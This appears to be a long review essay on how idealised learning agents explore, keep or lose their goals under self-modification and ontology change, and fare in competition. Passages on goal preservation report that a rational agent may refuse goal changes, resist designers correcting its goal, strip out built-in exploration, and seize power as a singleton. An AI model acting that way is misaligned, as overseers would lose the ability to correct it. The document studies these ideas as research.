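According to formulas that Villar and colleagues give for a trial of three treatments on a hundred patients, a doctor who worked backwards through every possible combination of results would need about 1.1 billion calculations, compared with 4,851 using the index. But most real problems don't meet the conditions. Banks and Sundaram prove that if switching between options has a cost, then in general no index of this kind exists. An agent that might want to return to an option should be more reluctant to leave it, and how likely it is to return depends on the other options.

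### Incomplete learning

The angler who leaves the better pond never finds out that it was better. The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that the same thing can happen to a business. He studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price, has a limited set of prices to choose from, and discounts future profits. The seller can learn about demand only by trying different prices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reports his conclusion that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth about demand. Later economists extended the result to sellers who can choose from much wider ranges of prices, and the phenomenon is now called incomplete learning.

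Harrison and colleagues give an example of how learning stops. A seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. On the first, the chance that a customer buys at price *p* is 1.4 − 0.9*p*, and on the second it is 0.8 − 0.3*p*. At a price of 1, both chances are one half, so sales at that price are no evidence for either curve. Suppose the seller thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first and always charges the price that should earn the most from the next customer. She then expects a customer to buy with probability 1 − 0.5*p*, which makes the best price exactly 1. She will charge it for ever, because nothing she observes can change her mind. She earns 0.50 per customer on average. If she knew which curve was correct, she could earn about 0.54 by charging 0.78 on the first, or about 0.53 by charging 1.33 on the second.

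This seller is short-sighted, since she ignores the value of what she could learn from a different price. But the economist McLennan showed in 1984 that a seller who takes that value fully into account can end up in the same position, because each experiment lowers her profit now and the knowledge adds only slightly to later profit, which she discounts. Harrison and colleagues also prove that two modified versions of the short-sighted policy keep the seller's total expected loss, compared with someone who knew the correct curve, below a fixed limit however many customers she serves. Both versions do this by steering her away from uninformative prices. She could therefore learn the truth at a limited total cost, but an agent that discounts the future may still reasonably choose not to.

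Whether a learner should ever stop exploring depends on how we judge its success. Villar and colleagues contrast two standards for a clinical trial. The first is the total number of patients cured, with later patients counting for less. A doctor following the best strategy by this standard may drop a good treatment after a few early failures. The second is how far the average result falls short of the best treatment's as the number of patients grows without limit. To guarantee that this shortfall disappears, a doctor must keep giving every treatment to some patients for ever, though she can give the worse ones less and less often.

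### AIXI and the limits of optimal learning

In a bandit problem, the agent knows from the start what its options are, and that a bad choice wastes one turn and has no other consequences. Hutter, one of the computer scientists whose definition of intelligence Weinbaum and Veitas criticise, proposed an ideal agent called AIXI that assumes much less. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each a prior probability, which is higher for simpler environments. It revises these probabilities as it observes what happens, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is the standard model of a perfect reasoner with a single fixed aim.

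Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually perform about as well, on average, as an agent that had known its environment from the start. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau had disproved this a year earlier. His main step was to show that AIXI at some point stops exploring, so it never finds anything valuable that it hasn't discovered by then. His proof covers every agent that starts with a fixed prior over the same environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. This surprised researchers who had assumed that such agents explored correctly.

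*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates why such an agent stops. Suppose one button always pays 1/2, while another pays nothing until some unknown step and then pays 1 every time. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second button never paying. It spreads the rest over all possible starting steps, with less for later ones, so that the probability that the button pays from the very beginning is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9, and a plan's value is the steady payoff per step that would be worth the same. Trying the second button once at the start, then keeping it if it pays and going back to the first if it doesn't, is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

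Suppose the agent tries the second button at step 100 and it pays nothing. The probability that the button will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, less than 0.5, so the agent never presses that button again. If the button starts to pay at step 500, the agent will not find out and will keep collecting half of what it could have had.

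Lattimore and Hutter define two ways in which an agent might avoid this. Both compare the reward the agent can expect from its current situation onwards with the reward that the best possible behaviour would bring from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the difference over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious errors for ever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal under both definitions, since nothing it could do from there would improve its situation.

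Lattimore and Hutter then prove that, for any computable discounting, no agent is strongly optimal in all computable deterministic environments. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent has to stop making long runs of "down", since it loses a substantial part of its discounted future reward on each one. With a discount factor of 0.9, three in a row is a long run. Now imagine a second environment that is identical until the agent has made its last long run, but in which one more would unlock a reward of 1 for ever. The agent sees the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way. In the second, it collects 1/2 for ever when it could have had at least 3/4.

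They also show that no agent that a computer could run is even weakly optimal in all of these environments. For any such agent, someone could write a program that predicts its next action and rewards only a different one. An agent that no computer could run can be weakly optimal under ordinary discounting, but no agent can be if its horizon lengthens in proportion to its age.

Researchers later designed an agent called Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as it discounts the future in the ordinary way or something close to it. This is consistent with the impossibility result because Lattimore and Hutter define an agent's policy as a fixed rule that gives one action for each history, whereas Inq decides at random whether to explore. Suppose an agent in the example above usually chooses "up", but at each step has a small,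 independent chance of choosing "down", which shrinks over time. Runs of three "down" choices become rarer, but if the probability shrinks slowly enough, they never stop occurring. At any moment, even halfway through a run, the agent will probably choose "up" next, so its prospects remain close to the best available. It will eventually find the reward that the agent with a fixed rule misses. Inq sets its probability of exploring according to how much information it expects to gain.

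Cohen and colleagues describe another agent that explores at random, by Thompson sampling, named after the statistician who proposed a version of it in 1933. From time to time the agent picks one of the environments it still considers possible, with a chance equal to the probability it assigns to that environment, and acts for a while as if it were certain to be there. The agent never rules out the true environment, so it keeps returning to the behaviour that suits that environment. If a false hypothesis implies that something better is available, the agent will at some point act on it and find out that it is false. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. It never stops exploring, but only as a side effect of how it picks which environment to act on. It places no value on novelty and doesn't calculate what it might learn.

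AIXI maximises expected reward under its own prior, so neither Inq nor the Thompson sampling agent can have a higher expected reward under that prior. An agent that cares only about reward, and reasons perfectly from such a prior, has no reason to adopt their methods. Their designers wanted a guarantee of eventual success in every environment, however improbable, and accepted some loss of expected reward to get it. A designer who wants an agent to explore for ever may therefore have to add something to the pursuit of reward, but some randomness in the agent's choices is enough.

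### Exploration in a dangerous world

Many results in reinforcement learning assume that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that if an agent explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, exploration will, with probability 1, either destroy or incapacitate it.

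The proof requires a "No Heaven" assumption about the agent's actual environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assumption is that no sequence of actions keeps them close to 1 for ever. Without it, an agent might find near-perfect rewards and have no reason to look further. The agent can still receive the maximum reward at times, even infinitely many times, as long as its discounted future reward never approaches the maximum.

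The proof begins by showing that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some sequence of actions only a limited number of times. It also has to be optimal in an environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but where trying the sequence once more would bring maximum reward for ever. The agent would never discover this, so it would not be optimal there. Now suppose that something it could try has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, and that opportunities to try it keep coming up. The agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37 per cent after a hundred attempts and 0.004 per cent after a thousand. Since the attempts never end, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

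If the agent isn't destroyed, its opportunities to destroy itself must stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction with any fixed probability, however small. This is a peculiar use of the word, and they acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But some of the many things a person or an autopilot can do could be fatal, and removing all of those opportunities would take away much of their normal power to act. Cohen and colleagues compare this with a mental hospital where staff keep pens away from patients who might harm themselves.

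The result applies to any event, not only destruction. A strongly optimal agent either causes the event or loses the ability to cause it. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, such as the one that uses Thompson sampling. In that case, the event either happens or is no longer available for any steady fraction of the time.

The theorem applies to agents that must do well in every computable environment and so cannot rule any of them out. It doesn't show that curiosity destroys every intelligent agent. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never find out without trying, and that he might be missing something wonderful, but he didn't jump. AIXI may likewise judge that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable given their theorem.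 Orseau's proof that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal seemed to reveal a defect, but that property may be what allows AIXI to survive.

They also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it did better than both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover something that its mentor wouldn't have tried. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, but a mentor who already knows which actions are dangerous can save it from having to learn this by trying them.

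### When payoffs keep changing

The pond the angler abandoned stays as she left it, so she never returns. She may have a reason to go back if unused options can change, as they can in problems mathematicians call restless bandits. Fryer and Harms (2013), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, point out that nobody knows the optimal strategy for these problems in general, but a small case can be worked out by hand.

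Suppose the second pond gives one kilogram a day when it is stocked and nothing when it is empty, and each night it has a one-in-ten chance of switching between the two states. The familiar pond still gives 0.6 kilograms a day and the discount factor is still 0.9. When the angler finds the second pond empty, the chance that it will be stocked the next day is 10 per cent. If she stays away, the chance rises to 18 per cent the day after, then 24 per cent, and keeps rising towards 50. Her best plan is to spend six days at the familiar pond and then check again, when the chance has reached about 40 per cent. She expects to catch only 0.4 kilograms on that day, but if the pond is stocked she can stay until it empties. This plan is worth about 6.3 kilograms from the time she finds the pond empty, compared with 6 if she never goes back. She will therefore keep checking for as long as the season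 lasts, even though her only goal is to catch fish.

Change doesn't always have this effect. If the pond had an even chance of switching every night, she could learn nothing about tomorrow from what she saw today. She would expect half a kilogram on any day and would never go there. Even at the slower rate, she would never go back if she lost 0.7 kilograms of fish each time she moved to the second pond. The direction in which an unused option changes also matters. Fryer and Harms study cases such as a student who decides each day whether to work hard at school. Her effort becomes more rewarding as she practises and less rewarding if she neglects her work. In their model the best strategy is to make an effort at first and, if the results are discouraging enough, to stop and never start again. A run of bad luck can lead even a talented student to do this.

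So an agent keeps exploring when its options change slowly enough for what it learns to stay useful, and when options it has rejected may improve. A paperclip maximiser with inventive rivals might well be in that position.

### What a single goal can explain

All the learners in these theorems either pursue one fixed aim or follow a procedure that a designer chose to guarantee good performance at it. None of them values novelty for its own sake, but they range from an angler who never tries the second pond to one who checks it every week for ever. They are idealised reasoners who make no calculation errors, so differences in intelligence can't explain why some explore more than others. How much they explore depends on how far ahead they look, what they believed at the start, whether a mistake could be fatal, and how quickly the world changes.

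Greater intelligence could therefore increase or decrease exploration. A more capable agent might plan further ahead, which would give it more reason to explore, or it might already know enough to see that an experiment would be useless or fatal. Some experiments test whether people explore more when they expect to have more choices left. If they do, that would be as consistent with pursuing a single goal as with a love of novelty.

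The theorems are much less informative about bounded agents, which cannot do the calculations and have to use rules of thumb. Researchers can test whether a built-in reward for novelty is good by simulating agents with different rewards.

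## Whether a single goal survives learning, self-modification and competition

Even if a paperclip maximiser is possible, it could be short-lived. The learners in the theorems above cannot change their goals, but a capable machine might rewrite its own program or persuade its makers to do so. Its goal could also shift unintentionally as it learned more about the world. And it might meet rivals that outgrew it because they had different goals.

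### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose someone offers a paperclip maximiser an upgrade that would make it want staples instead. It predicts that it would then make staples, which doesn't serve its current goal, so it declines. For this reason, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. Bostrom makes a similar argument and thinks that keeping a goal is in one sense more fundamental than staying alive. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect one copy if another with the same goal carries on.

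Bostrom also lists exceptions. If others can inspect an agent's goals, the agent may gain by changing them, since partners would trust it more if it valued keeping its promises as an end in itself. It may also change its goals to please others who want it to have different ones. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. If some part of its goal takes up a lot of memory but will probably never affect a decision, it may delete that part. Such deletions would simplify the goals of an agent with many values. A single-minded agent could gain a second final value by agreeing to adopt one as part of a bargain.

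Everitt, Filan and colleagues examined the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent chooses at every step how to act in the world and what goal or rule of behaviour it will have at the next step. They assume that it can make any change it likes, so whether it makes one depends on how it evaluates the future.

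In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that every situation satisfies perfectly. Suppose it has 100 games left, and would win 60 if it kept trying but only 5 if it stopped caring about chess. Their "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. It scores the future at 100 if it uses the bug and 60 if it doesn't, so it uses the bug. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present goal, but assumes that changing itself won't affect how it plays. It expects 60 wins either way, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present goal, but correctly predicts how it would play after the change. It expects 5 wins with the bug and 60 without, so it leaves its goal alone.

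Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible plan, each later version of it will act as well, judged by the original goal, as the first version would have. At each step, if a new version would do worse after even one observation that the agent thinks possible, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the present version, so a perfect planner would not adopt it. The agent may still rewrite itself, perhaps to think faster, but only in ways that don't make it worse at pursuing its original goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one of such an agent's best plans leaves the agent unmodified. The newer theorem covers all of its best plans.

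The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect it, and that changes inside the agent don't affect what it observes of the world. The second assumption excludes Bostrom's bargaining partners, who respond to what they can see of the agent's goals. The theorem doesn't rule out other people changing the goal, or the chess program tampering with the board so that it appears to win.

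The proof works for any goal that scores an agent's history of actions and observations, even one with fifty separate terms, so it doesn't depend on the agent being single-minded. Everitt and colleagues mention a goal that gives higher scores to observations the agent had thought unlikely. An agent with that goal would value surprise for its own sake, and would have as much reason to keep valuing it as the paperclip maximiser has to keep wanting paperclips.

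Exploration that doesn't serve the agent's goal is less likely to last. A designer may build in random exploration, or Thompson sampling, because a perfect planner might otherwise explore too little. Everitt and colleagues point out that these methods usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove them from itself. It may also resist designers who want to correct its goal. If they intended it to learn its goal gradually, it may stop this learning early and keep the goal it has so far.

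### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent plans perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study four kinds of imperfect agent. The first sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one. The other three plan perfectly, but one has a slightly incorrect goal, one has slightly inaccurate beliefs about the world, and one discounts the future too steeply.

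An agent can get steadily worse only if it makes imperfect choices. Suppose an agent can gain between 0 and 1 units of value at each step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so the best possible future is worth 10 units. Its initial plan may fall short of the best by up to 0.01 units. If it couldn't modify itself and stayed equally careful, at any step it would stand to lose at most 0.01 units of future value. If it can modify itself, that limit rises by about 11 per cent at every step, so it can lose 0.1 units after 22 steps, 1 after 44 and all 10 after 66.

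Discounting makes this possible. Valued at the start, the loss of everything from the 67th step onwards amounts to slightly less than 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error. The agent may therefore adopt a version of itself that will behave well for 66 steps and badly for ever after. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same proportional error, a total loss would fall within the margin only after about 690 steps, so a more patient agent is safer for longer.

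The formulas that Tětek and colleagues derive give these limits when each error is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9:

| Imperfection | Largest loss at the start (out of 10) | After 44 steps | After 66 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices fall short of the best | 0.01 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Its goal gives slightly wrong values | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Its probabilities are slightly wrong | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

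The agents with a wrong goal or wrong beliefs can lose more at first, but the limit on their losses stays the same however long they run. They always do what they judge best, so they never make a change they consider harmful. The same is true of the agent that discounts the future too steeply.

These limits describe the worst case, and a typical careless agent might do much better. In the model, the agent can also make any change at any moment, and nobody can correct it. An agent that knew it was prone to error might be more reluctant to modify itself, though Tětek and colleagues observe that it could make the same kind of error in that reasoning.

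Every real agent chooses imperfectly, so the proof about perfect planners offers little assurance that an actual paperclip maximiser would remain one. The result doesn't show what it might become instead. Later versions could do worse by the standard of the old goal whether they had many values, one new value as narrow as the old one, or no clear aim at all.

### When the agent's concepts change

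Everitt's agents have goals about their own actions and observations, whose meaning never changes. A goal about the outside world is harder to hold fixed because the agent has to state it in concepts that it may later revise. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology here is an agent's model of what exists. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), he imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the agent would no longer know what counts as success.

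One solution is to define the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives. AIXI, the ideal reasoner that maximises its reward signal, never has an ontological crisis, because its reward signal is the same whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change the world. The signal only stands in for those changes, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

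He proposes instead to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. For each state in the new model, his method assigns probabilities to the old states it might correspond to. It searches for the probabilities that let each model most accurately predict the other's predictions. The value of a new state is then the average value of those old states, weighted by those probabilities.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divided the new middle square almost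 evenly between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

The result is less reassuring if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four squares. With the same probabilities, the new fourth square would be worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5, so a second square would now partly satisfy a goal that only one square satisfied before. It would be hard to say whether the agent had kept its goal or changed it slightly, because the old goal was defined only for four squares.

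De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and presented it to start a discussion. It applies only to a limited class of simple models, requires too much computation for large ones, and can get stuck on different answers depending on where the search begins.

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argues more broadly in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that agents don't tend to divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay as they are. Some parts of an agent change as it gets cleverer, but they don't converge on the same result in every agent. She rejects both the view that intelligence and goals are basically independent and the view that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

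One of Taylor's arguments starts from ontological change. A more intelligent agent tends to have a more realistic model of the world, and its most natural goals are those it can state simply in that model. Wanting paperclips is natural for a mind of roughly human intelligence, but a much simpler mind couldn't form the idea, and a much more capable one might find it an awkward way to describe matter. She knows of no satisfactory way to carry an old goal over into a new ontology, and says a good one would change her mind on this argument.

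An agent may still be able to use a concept that fits awkwardly with its understanding of the world. A physicist who thinks of a table as mostly empty space can still buy one, and a superintelligence might keep track of paperclips just as easily. Taylor's argument is stronger against the claim that all goals are equally likely at every level of intelligence than against the claim that a clever paperclip maximiser could keep wanting paperclips.

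Taylor also argues that reflection can change people's values. People who think hard about what they value often notice inconsistencies and adjust. Someone may realise that their caution about small bets implies absurd choices about large ones, and become less cautious. Taylor finds it hard to see this as a person learning new facts while their values stay the same. She admits that her arguments are intuitive and not rigorous.

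For a more formal model, Taylor uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. The market may settle on almost any probability for a statement that the given axioms can neither prove nor disprove, so further thought doesn't lead every reasoner to the same answer. But the probability still changes along the way, as trading makes it more consistent with the market's other probabilities. If an agent stored its values as statements of this kind, thinking would change those values too. Taylor's example shows that a reasoner could work this way, but a designer might build a machine that keeps its goal separate from the statements it reasons about.

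An observer may be unable to tell a machine's beliefs from its values. Suppose a machine can open a shop worth 10 if demand is high and nothing if it is low, or take a safe option worth 4. If it thinks the chance of high demand is 30 per cent, the shop has an expected value of 3, and it takes the safe option. Another machine thinks the chance is 60 per cent, but cares half as much as the first about everything that happens when demand is high, and 1.75 times as much about everything that happens when it is low. It also values the shop at 3 and the safe option at 4. The difference in values cancels the difference in beliefs, so the two machines agree about every choice that depends on demand. Taylor regards this as one of her weaker arguments, because one could reply that only some beliefs resemble values.

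People seem to be oblique in her sense. The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that a human value is not any single part of the brain, concept or plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a warmth that soon fades, without being drawn back into their old habits together. On this view, valuing a friend includes the shared habits as well as the feeling, so the value would be hard to keep fixed while everything else in the mind changed. But tsvibt allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values in a separate part.

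Even if Taylor is right, an agent that started with one goal won't necessarily end up with many. Like the program that fetched cheese, it might replace its goal with another just as narrow.

### From many values to few

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, expects learning to reduce the number of an agent's values. In *Value systematization*, he describes how an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, someone who objects separately to lying, theft and broken promises might conclude that all three are wrong because they harm people. She would then have one value instead of three, and may accept a harmless lie she would once have refused to tell and worry about harms her old rules didn't cover.

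Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for an advanced AI to acquire unintended, far-reaching goals that would give it a reason to seize power. His proposal contradicts the idea that intelligence enriches goals, because training might give a machine a jumble of preferences and intelligence might then turn it into something close to a single-minded optimiser.

Ngo's process doesn't have to go that far. A cleverer mind may describe each of its values more compactly, but it can also form values that a simpler mind could not have. A mathematician may want to prove a theorem that her younger self could not have understood. Her list of values could grow even as she simplified every item on it. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the evidence from people is mixed, since some adults organise everything around one principle while others find more and more things to care about.

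We may also misread an agent's values when it acts on a wider scale. A father who wants his two children to breathe clean air might campaign for lower emissions across the country. He would act much like someone who valued the nation's health for its own sake, although he cared about it only for his children's sake. An agent that plans on a larger scale can acquire broad instrumental goals without systematising its final ones.

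### Pressure to be consistent

An agent's values might also become more orderly because disorderly preferences can lead to guaranteed losses. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap. It can trade its apple for a banana, then for a carrot, then for an apple, and end up where it started but three pennies poorer. Some writers argue that highly capable machines will avoid such losses and will therefore behave as if they maximised expected utility. The argument depends on a theorem that an agent behaves this way if its preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which is that they don't go round in a circle.

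The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), finds problems at every stage of the argument. Nobody has shown that an agent is guaranteed a loss if it violates the condition called continuity, which requires it to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of disaster. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return.

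Capable agents also may not avoid every loss they could. To exploit an agent's circular preferences, someone has to know about them and have the right things to trade, and a person in that position can often exploit the agent more easily by lying. Making all of an agent's preferences consistent also uses computation that might do more good elsewhere. Bales gives the example of company boards, which face fierce competition yet decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular even if no member's are. He adds that many animals meet the conditions for consistent preferences more closely than people do, possibly because a mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to reconcile.

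An agent with circular preferences may even have a reason to keep them. Suppose the fruit trader built a successor that was identical except that it preferred a carrot to an apple. The successor would pay to swap its apples for carrots, and the trader would regard this as paying to be worse off. The case for preserving goals can therefore apply to inconsistent goals too.

Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that pressure to avoid losses will push advanced AI towards more consistent preferences, especially in situations that it often meets and where others could exploit it. In one of her arguments, Taylor assumes the stronger claim that very intelligent agents come close to maximising expected utility, so Bales's objections apply to that argument too.

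His last objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, matters most to the question of how many goals an agent has and what kind they are. The fruit trader maximises one if it wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. So even a proof that all capable agents maximise expected utility would not show whether they value one thing or a thousand, or whether they value novelty. To find that out, we would need independent evidence about which utility functions advanced machines are likely to have.

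### Whether competition favours agents that value intelligence

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when agents compete, those with a "semantically thin" goal, such as making paperclips, tend to lose to those that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world better. It accepts that intelligence doesn't make an agent moral and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible.

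According to the essay, a thin goal, such as making paperclips, takes a lot of effort to keep. The agent must preserve its concept of a paperclip every time it revises its physics. It must keep treating paperclips as its final end even after discovering that it wants them only because of an accident of training, and it must refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable. Meanwhile, it has to defend itself against rivals that pursue power and ability directly. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake doesn't need to justify everything it does in terms of paperclips, so on this view it should pull ahead.

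How far a machine falls behind by maintaining its goal depends on whether the upkeep grows with its resources. Suppose two machines each start with 1,000 units of resources, which grow by 10 per cent a year, and one uses 1 unit in the first year to keep its idea of a paperclip up to date. If it keeps using 1 unit a year, it never falls more than 1 per cent behind the other. If it uses a thousandth of its resources every year, it falls to a tenth of the other's size in about 2,500 years and continues to lose ground. The essay suggests that the upkeep would begin to matter at a cosmic scale, but doesn't estimate how much would be needed.

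A learning agent may also have to revise its idea of intelligence, and an agent that values intelligence may spend resources on it that its rivals save. A paperclip maximiser can study physics and collect computers for as long as they help. The author concedes this, and replies that selection also tests whether an agent's motives survive repeated upheavals. But an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake will keep seeking it after it has stopped being useful, like the machine that would have spent all of its thousand days on research. Competition should favour an agent that acquires intelligence when it is useful and stops when it isn't, and such an agent could have almost any final goal.

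The essay's main example of goals broadening is humanity. Selection gave people drives to explore the next valley and to win status, and people have since built particle colliders, gone to Antarctica and devoted their lives to chess. The author infers that intelligence broadens the goals it serves, and that what begins as a means can become an end. The essay presents this only as weak evidence, which seems right. People started with many drives, so we can learn little from their history about a machine that starts with one. People also still pursue the old goals, as the author admits, citing dinner, flirting and Las Vegas.

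A reader of the essay objected that ants are very successful without being clever, because they are well adapted to their surroundings. Small programs might do even better, since they could reproduce quickly with few resources and copy useful mechanisms from one another more reliably than animals can pass on genes. Huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might then defeat a few very intelligent ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This reply works if the intelligent agents have the time and the means to change the environment, but in the scenario the reader described, the simple agents multiply too fast for that.

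Competition might also disadvantage open-ended agents. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers a future in which competition removes agents that use resources for play and art. By the same growth calculation, if one machine devotes a hundredth of each year's growth to play or to curiosity about useless things, and its rival devotes none, the first will fall to a tenth of the rival's size in about 2,500 years.

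Play and curiosity can also help an agent, since exploring freely might lead it to discoveries that its rivals miss. If those discoveries are worth more than the resources that play uses, selection would favour the playful agent. The same reasoning may therefore count against a machine that makes paperclips, one that makes art, or neither, depending on losses and gains that nobody has measured. It also requires competition to last, since the effect on either machine would be small in its first century.

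### If one agent wins

Competition stops mattering if a single agent defeats all the others. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for an agent that faces no significant rivals and can decide by itself what happens in the world. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection to its thesis. A machine with a thin goal would only have to get far enough ahead of more adaptable minds once, because it could then prevent any others from developing.

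The author replies that a singleton still has to think hard. It must watch for new threats, repair itself and make sure that the machines it builds don't turn against it. It could not fully predict some of these threats, so it would keep using its intelligence. This is plausible, but it shows only that the singleton would need intelligence as a means. With no rivals left, it would face no penalty for wanting paperclips, and it could maintain its defences to protect its paperclip factories.

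Bostrom describes how a very modest goal could support a lot of activity. An agent that wanted just 32 paperclips might make them and then keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but an agent with nothing better to do would go on checking and collecting resources for more checks.

The essay also suggests that any real agent clever enough to conquer the world would notice that its goal was an accident of training, but an agent could notice this and keep the goal. Most parents who learn that they love their children because of natural selection go on loving them. The agent would need another value to object to its goal's origins, and a single-minded optimiser has no other.

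The stronger part of the reply is that a real machine would not be a perfect utility maximiser with a goal safe from drift. Tětek and colleagues' result supports this. A singleton that made small errors whenever it modified itself, or built others to help it, could lose its goal even without a rival. But this would support the essay's thesis only if the errors led towards valuing intelligence, not just away from paperclips.

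The author lists several observations that would count against the thesis. Increasingly capable AI models might keep the exact targets of their training even as their understanding of the world changes greatly. Machines that modify themselves might protect their original goals rather than drift towards keeping more options open. It would also count against the thesis if agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments, or if reflection generally left narrow goals unchanged in people and machines. A singleton that locked in a thin goal before selection could act would make the thesis much less comforting, even if the thesis were true in the long run.

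Researchers could look for most of these, though the list includes no thresholds for the size of the change or the complexity of the environment. One reader found a claim in the essay plausible but had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

### What has been proved

The proofs all concern self-modification. A perfect planner that judges the future by its present goal, and knows what each change to itself would do, will not make changes that harm that goal. An agent that makes small errors in its choices may make such changes, and in the worst case its losses grow exponentially. Both results apply whether the agent values novelty or paperclips. Neither gives the probability that a particular fallible machine would lose its goal, which someone would need to know to predict its future.

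Everything beyond that is conjecture, some of it well argued. De Blanc's corridor shows that an agent can carry a goal into a new model in one very small case, but neither Taylor's doubts about larger cases nor Ngo's expectation that many values will collapse into a few is backed by proof. The claims about competition are the least certain because they depend on how much keeping a thin goal, loving knowledge or playing disadvantages an agent. In a small simulated world, a programmer can set the size of those disadvantages and see which agents do best.

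## Simulations that search for the best goals to give an agent

A programmer who wants a simulated agent to collect food would normally reward it only for collecting food. But an agent with little foresight or a poor memory may collect more food if the programmer also rewards it for doing things it hasn't done lately. Simulations can measure the difference. The programmer can also change the agent's abilities and search for the best reward again, to see whether rewarding novelty becomes more or less useful as those abilities improve.

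### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) set out the optimal reward framework in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They fix an objective, such as the number of worms an agent eats in its lifetime, and choose a kind of agent, a range of worlds it might live in and a list of candidate internal rewards. For each candidate, they simulate many lifetimes in which the agent learns to maximise that reward, and count the worms it eats. They look for the reward *r* that maximises E[F(*h*)], where *h* is everything that happens in a lifetime spent pursuing *r*, F(*h*) is the number of worms eaten, and E is the average over worlds and luck.

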